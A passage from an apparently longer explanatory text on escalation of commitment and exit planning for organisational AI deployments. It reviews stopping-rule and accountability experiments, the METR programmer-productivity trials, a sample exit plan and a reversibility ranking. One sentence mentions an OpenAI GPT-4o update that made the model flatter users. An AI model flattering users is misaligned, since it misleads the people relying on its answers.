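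The same arithmetic can be used to set a budget for reversibility. If the chance of failure is 40%, cutting the exit cost from £4 million to £1 million before an early review raises the expected value by £1.2 million, so the organisation could reasonably spend up to that much on trained staff, portable data and practice. This partly answers Croy's objection that Collingridge offered no way to decide how much to spend on keeping options open. But the budget depends on somebody's estimate of the chance of failure, and an enthusiastic manager who puts it at 10% would value the same protection at only £0.3 million.

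Reversibility matters more as the possible loss grows. If a wrong forecast would cost £16 million instead of £6 million, an irreversible deployment has an expected value of −£0.4 million. With the early review and the option to exit for £1 million, its expected value is still £5.2 million.

### Stopping rules and new decision makers

The worked example assumes that managers leave when the review shows they should. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested whether senior executives would do so. The executives considered launching a new product and later learned that it was failing. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, report that between 45% and 100% of them kept it, depending on the condition. Twenty academic experts saw the financial figures for the choice to keep or drop the product, and all of them chose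 to drop it.

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin tested five decision aids. Better information did not help much, and neither did having executives set their own stopping rule at launch, because some of them later ignored it. The two most effective aids were committing executives in advance to a rule they had not written and bringing in a new person to decide whether to stop. The new person did slightly better, but neither aid fully removed the bias.

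These results suggest that writing down a personal limit is unlikely to keep a manager objective. They are also relevant to frontier developers, which write their own capability thresholds, although a company that publishes its policy can at least be criticized for ignoring it.

Biyalogorsky and colleagues then tried to find out why people stay with failing projects. They asked business students and mid-level managers to consider a $2.5 million investment in an improved valve for trucks. In the scenario, some participants made the launch decision themselves and could expect rapid promotion if the product succeeded. Others only gave anonymous opinions about the market, then spent two years on a different project. Everyone later learned that the valve had a production problem nobody could fix, and that selling the equipment would bring in more than continuing. Of the 130 people in the final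 analysis, 68 chose to continue anyway.

Biyalogorsky and colleagues blame people's initial beliefs more than their responsibility for the launch. People who were optimistic about the product at the start gave too little weight to the bad news, even if someone else had decided to launch it. Once the researchers controlled for these beliefs, involvement in the launch no longer had a statistically significant effect.

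This is weaker evidence against responsibility than it sounds, because the estimated effect hardly changed. Involvement multiplied the odds of continuing by about 2.3 before the adjustment and 2.2 after it. The estimate mainly became less precise. Beliefs clearly mattered in this experiment, and responsibility may have mattered too.

An independent decision maker needs to be new to the project as well as free of blame for it. A colleague who was impressed by the supplier's demonstrations may be nearly as reluctant to stop the project as the manager who signed the contract.

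Describing the first decision differently may make it unnecessary to replace the decision maker. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) presented projects as *real options*, in which an early payment buys the right, but not the obligation, to continue later. People who had first assessed a project this way treated later bad news as more negative and more important, and they escalated their commitment less. The researchers concluded that keeping the same decision maker was an advantage in this case.

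An office could use this idea at almost no expense. Describing a trial as "phase one of the rollout" makes stopping look like a failure to finish. The office could instead write that it is paying £50,000 to learn whether staff can check a draft in five minutes, so that a clear "no" is a result it paid for. But Boulding and Staelin worked on all three of these studies, so the findings need support from other research groups.

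### Accountability, blame and reassurance

Organisations more often try to control escalation by holding managers to account. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared several techniques for reducing escalation by having students allocate a company's marketing money and then reconsider after poor results. Students escalated less when they expected to explain how they had reached their decision (*process accountability*). Setting minimum targets in advance and making failure less threatening also reduced escalation, but judging students on results tended to increase it.

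FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* page records one replication of the accountability finding, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and lists it as failed. Their first experiment stayed as close to the original as possible and found no effect. A second experiment, with more participants and stronger accountability instructions, also found none. An organisation may have other good reasons to make managers explain their reasoning, but it should not count on this to stop a failing deployment. The replication did not test minimum targets, so the evidence for them rests on other work, such as the finding that executives followed a fixed rule better than their own.

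Reassuring managers can backfire. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) tested the idea in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management* on 123 employees of an international engineering firm, all with managerial experience. They used a hypothetical scenario that the firm's management had helped make realistic. A division had set aside $100,000 to win a sale and had spent $60,000 of it when the customer seemed likely to choose a competitor. Participants could stop, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering the full $100,000.

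Paying $40,000 for a chance at $100,000 is worthwhile only if that chance is above 40%, so everyone should have stopped. The researchers varied who had authorised the spending and whether that person's judgement had supposedly been good or poor. They also asked participants for the minimum chance of success they would need to continue.

| Who authorised the spending | Feedback on that decision | Chose to continue | Average lowest chance they would accept |
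|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Good judgement | 21 of 31 | 29% |
| The participant | Poor judgement | 9 of 29 | 49% |
| A predecessor | Good judgement | 11 of 28 | 41% |
| A predecessor | Poor judgement | 15 of 30 | 40% |

Overall, half of the responsible managers continued, compared with 45% of newcomers, so changing the manager alone would have achieved little. Praise made responsible managers too willing to gamble, and criticism made them so cautious that on average they would have turned down a 45% chance worth taking. The newcomers were almost exactly right on average, but they disagreed widely, and nearly half accepted a bet with a 20% chance of success.

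The feedback may not explain all of these differences, because the description of stopping also varied, and that alone could have changed people's answers. Those who received praise read that stopping would "save the remaining $40,000", while those who received criticism read that it meant accepting a $60,000 loss.

Dunegan and colleagues suggest keeping the original managers and presenting disappointing results in a negative light. That advice is risky in a real organisation, because managers who expect blame have a reason to conceal or distort bad news. Dunegan's participants had accurate figures and could not hide anything, but Keil and colleagues found that people did conceal or distort bad news in many escalating software projects. An organisation could instead promise not to punish anyone for stopping, without saying that the original choice was a good one.

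*Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found a similar problem outside the laboratory, in commercial lending. Closer monitoring and a change of decision maker both reduced escalation. But the bank's safeguard relied on risk ratings from the lenders it was supposed to restrain. Some lenders resisted lowering a borrower's rating when doing so would bring the bank's intervention, and then increased their commitment to that borrower.

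An AI deployment has the same weakness if its manager reports the error rate that would trigger a review. The manager may be able to avoid the review without lying, by classifying a few doubtful cases as user mistakes or deciding that last month was unusual.

### Reviews at every stage

Companies that develop new products often divide the work into stages, with a review, or *gate*, between stages. At each gate somebody must approve the next stage or end the project. In theory, each gate is a chance to exit, and exiting earlier costs less.

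Managers often let weak projects through anyway. In *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, Schmidt and Calantone had managers make a decision at every stage of a hypothetical project to test whether innovative products are harder to stop. Biyalogorsky and colleagues report that they are, and that the high commitment they inspire often leads to further spending on failing projects. An AI system may well inspire the same commitment, particularly if the organisation has told its staff and the public that it is a leader in AI.

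Frequent reviews also create a problem, because a manager who wants more information usually has to keep going to get it. Moser, Wolff and Soucek studied this in *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*, using a simulated 22-month training programme in which students played the manager of a disappointing trainee. At each of eight reviews, they could read messages about the trainee, most of them negative, and then keep, transfer or dismiss the person.

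Moser and colleagues found that expecting to explain their decisions to a committee of experts reduced students' escalation more at later reviews than at early ones. They attribute this to the time people need to gather information. The time spent searching also made students more committed, and accountability became less effective at keeping their search balanced.

The experiment analysed only 76 students in three groups, so its support for accountability is weaker evidence than the failed replication. Its account of delay is more useful. Collecting one more month of data sounds prudent at every review, but eight such extensions can make a deployment permanent. A plan should therefore limit the number of extensions, and anyone who asks for one should name the result that would change the decision.

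### Why users' impressions are a poor measure

The simplest way to review an AI assistant is to ask its users whether it helps. In 2025 the nonprofit METR tested how reliable such answers are. It recruited 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 real tasks on open-source software they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

The programmers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had reduced the time by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

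The size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a plausible range from 2% to 39%, and METR studied a small group of experts working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025. But the gap between the programmers' impression and the measured result was large, and it remained after they had used the tools. If an office had asked these programmers whether to renew, they would have confidently and mistakenly said yes.

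The 19% figure is not a reliable guide to AI today. METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. In February 2026 it estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for programmers from the earlier trial and by 4% for new recruits. The ranges for both estimates included a small slowdown, but METR thought the true gain was probably larger. Its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic also suggests a substantial gain.

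METR had trouble measuring the gain because some programmers would no longer work without AI. Some declined to join the follow-up, and 30% to 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. These were presumably tasks where AI helped most, so leaving them out made AI look less useful. An organisation that waits a year to evaluate its AI system may face the same difficulty, even if the system is excellent.

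The reversal also shows that a decision against using AI needs a review date as much as a decision to use it. A company that banned AI programming tools because of the 2025 result would have been acting on an outdated forecast within months.

Users' impressions still have some value because users can notice a fault that nobody thought to measure, as OpenAI's expert testers did before the release of the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. How users feel about a system also affects whether they use it. Their comments are a good reason to investigate, but time and errors still need to be recorded.

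### A model exit plan

The licensing department from the earlier example could put these lessons into a one-page plan. Suppose it handles 10,000 letters a year and a letter takes 20 minutes before the assistant is deployed.

| Part of the plan | What the department writes |
|---|---|
| Forecast | Within six months, the assistant will cut the average time per letter, including checking, from 20 minutes to 10. |
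| Measure | The office randomly sends letters either to staff with the assistant or to clerks without it, and times both. Reviewers who do not know which is which count the errors. |
| Threshold | The assistant fails if it saves less than five minutes a letter or causes more errors than the clerks make. |
| Date | The review takes place on 30 June, six months after the start. The department may extend the trial once, by three months. |
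| Independent decision maker | A finance manager who had no part in the purchase decides. The assistant stops unless that manager approves it. |
| Working fallback | Two clerks answer one letter in twenty by the old procedure. |
| Rehearsed withdrawal | Before the review, the office works for two days without the assistant and records the backlog. |

The department should write down its forecast, and the most likely ways it could be wrong, before it sees any results. It also needs to set the threshold separately from the forecast. A saving of seven minutes would pass, but the forecast of ten minutes would still have been too optimistic, and the department should not use that forecast to justify a new task.

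A threshold is useful only if the measurement is precise enough. Suppose times for individual letters vary with a standard deviation of ten minutes. With 20 letters in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about six minutes, so the department could not reliably tell a saving of five minutes from none. With 200 in each group, the margin is about two minutes. If clerks write one letter in twenty, the department will have 250 clerk-written letters in six months, which is enough.

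The department should also test at least one rival product on the same letters. Otherwise it will check S, the value of staying, but not L, the value of the best alternative.

The finance manager should control the criteria as well as the final decision. Otherwise the licensing manager could lower the threshold in May and make the June review too easy to pass. If the department learns something that justifies changing the criteria, it should make the change before it knows the results, give its reasons and keep the old version on record. An automatic stop also puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as OpenAI's alarm procedure does.

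The experiments provide reasonable evidence for using a threshold that the manager did not set and for bringing in a new decision maker, although neither worked perfectly. None of the experiments tested the fallback or the rehearsal, so support for those parts of the plan comes from the cases and the arithmetic.

A rehearsal can show that leaving is easier than people feared, as it was at the Pentagon, or that the old procedure no longer works. Two days is long enough to discover a missing password or a forgotten filing code but too short to show how staff would cope after a month, so a hospital or a bank would need a longer test on a small part of its work. European financial rules require banks to test their exit plans for critical functions, but most offices have no such duty.

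### Ranking deployment steps by reversibility

A small trial hardly needs a two-day rehearsal, and some decisions are too final for any exit plan to help. The ranking below starts with the steps that are easiest to undo.

| Deployment step | What it takes to undo | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Revocable access for a few users, with no links to other systems | Closing their accounts | Data they have already shared |
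| Everyday use across an organisation | Moving everyone to another tool or method | Habits and lost practice |
| Connections to databases, prompts and automated workflows | Rebuilding, testing and new approvals | Tools that nobody rebuilds |
| Removing the staff or procedures that the system replaced | Hiring and training new people | Gaps in knowledge that nobody wrote down |
| Automated decisions about people's money, health or freedom | Finding and compensating everyone affected | Harm that money cannot repair |
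| Publishing a model's weights | Nobody can recall every copy | The copies and any altered versions |

The order is approximate. For example, a wrong decision about a small refund is easier to correct than the loss of a skilled team. Personal attachment can also make an early step harder to reverse, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

An organisation can use the ranking to decide how much evidence it needs. It might let a team try a new assistant for a month on little more than a hunch, if the data are not sensitive. The assistant should pass a measured review before the organisation connects it to a case database. The organisation should keep its existing staff until the assistant has worked through a busy season and at least one change of model.

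Some of these steps happen without anyone deciding to take them. The licensing department probably saw not replacing its two retired clerks as a routine staffing matter. The exit plan should therefore require the same approval for leaving such a post empty as for giving the assistant another task.

Publishing weights is different because a developer cannot withdraw them if its forecast about misuse proves wrong, so any threshold has to apply before release. A developer can first offer revocable access and watch how people use the model, although this won't show everything users could do by altering their own copy. The ranking is almost reversed for a customer, who can keep a downloaded copy.

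### The price of keeping the exit open

The most obvious danger of an exit plan is *premature exit*, when a review stops a deployment that would have succeeded. In the worked example, suppose a sound deployment has broken even by the time of the review. Stopping it then gives up £10 million and adds £1 million in exit costs. A review that catches every failure still does more harm than good if it wrongly stops more than about 24% of sound deployments. If it catches only half of the failures, the limit is about 12%.

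AI systems are especially vulnerable to this error because staff need time to learn them, and an early review may measure staff inexperience rather than the system's performance. The single extension in the model plan gives staff more time to learn. The department could also respond to a narrow failure by limiting the assistant to the task it does best, then measuring again before removing it altogether.

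Any measure that decides a project's future encourages gaming. If only speed counts, staff can meet the target by sending worse letters. If the manager chooses which letters the assistant handles, it will get the easy ones. Random assignment and a separate count of errors make both tricks harder, but a supplier could still tune its product to the test and neglect everything else. The finance manager should occasionally check something outside the plan, such as how many people wrote back because they had not understood their letter.

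*Duplicate systems* also cost money, though perhaps less than managers expect. If the assistant saves ten minutes a letter, having clerks write 500 letters a year without it takes about 83 extra hours, or roughly two weeks of one person's time. This gives the department a comparison group and lets two people each practise the old procedure about five times a week. A hospital that ran two complete scheduling systems would pay far more and might create new errors when synchronizing them. It would do better to keep its data in a form that another system can read and to rehearse on one ward.

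The hardest drawback to measure is weaker effort. People may not bother to learn a system that could disappear in June, and a supplier may assign its best engineers to a customer that has signed for five years. The exit plan could then cause the failure it was meant to detect. In the worked example, the early exit is worth having unless it lowers the chance of success from 60% to below about 47%, which a half-hearted trial could do.

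A guaranteed period of serious use reduces this problem. The department can promise staff six months with proper training and no talk of cancellation unless something dangerous happens. It can also pay the supplier a bonus for meeting the threshold. A safety criterion should apply from the start. If the assistant starts sending applicants' private details to the wrong people, the office should be able to stop it the same day, and the two clerks who still know the old procedure can start on the most urgent letters.
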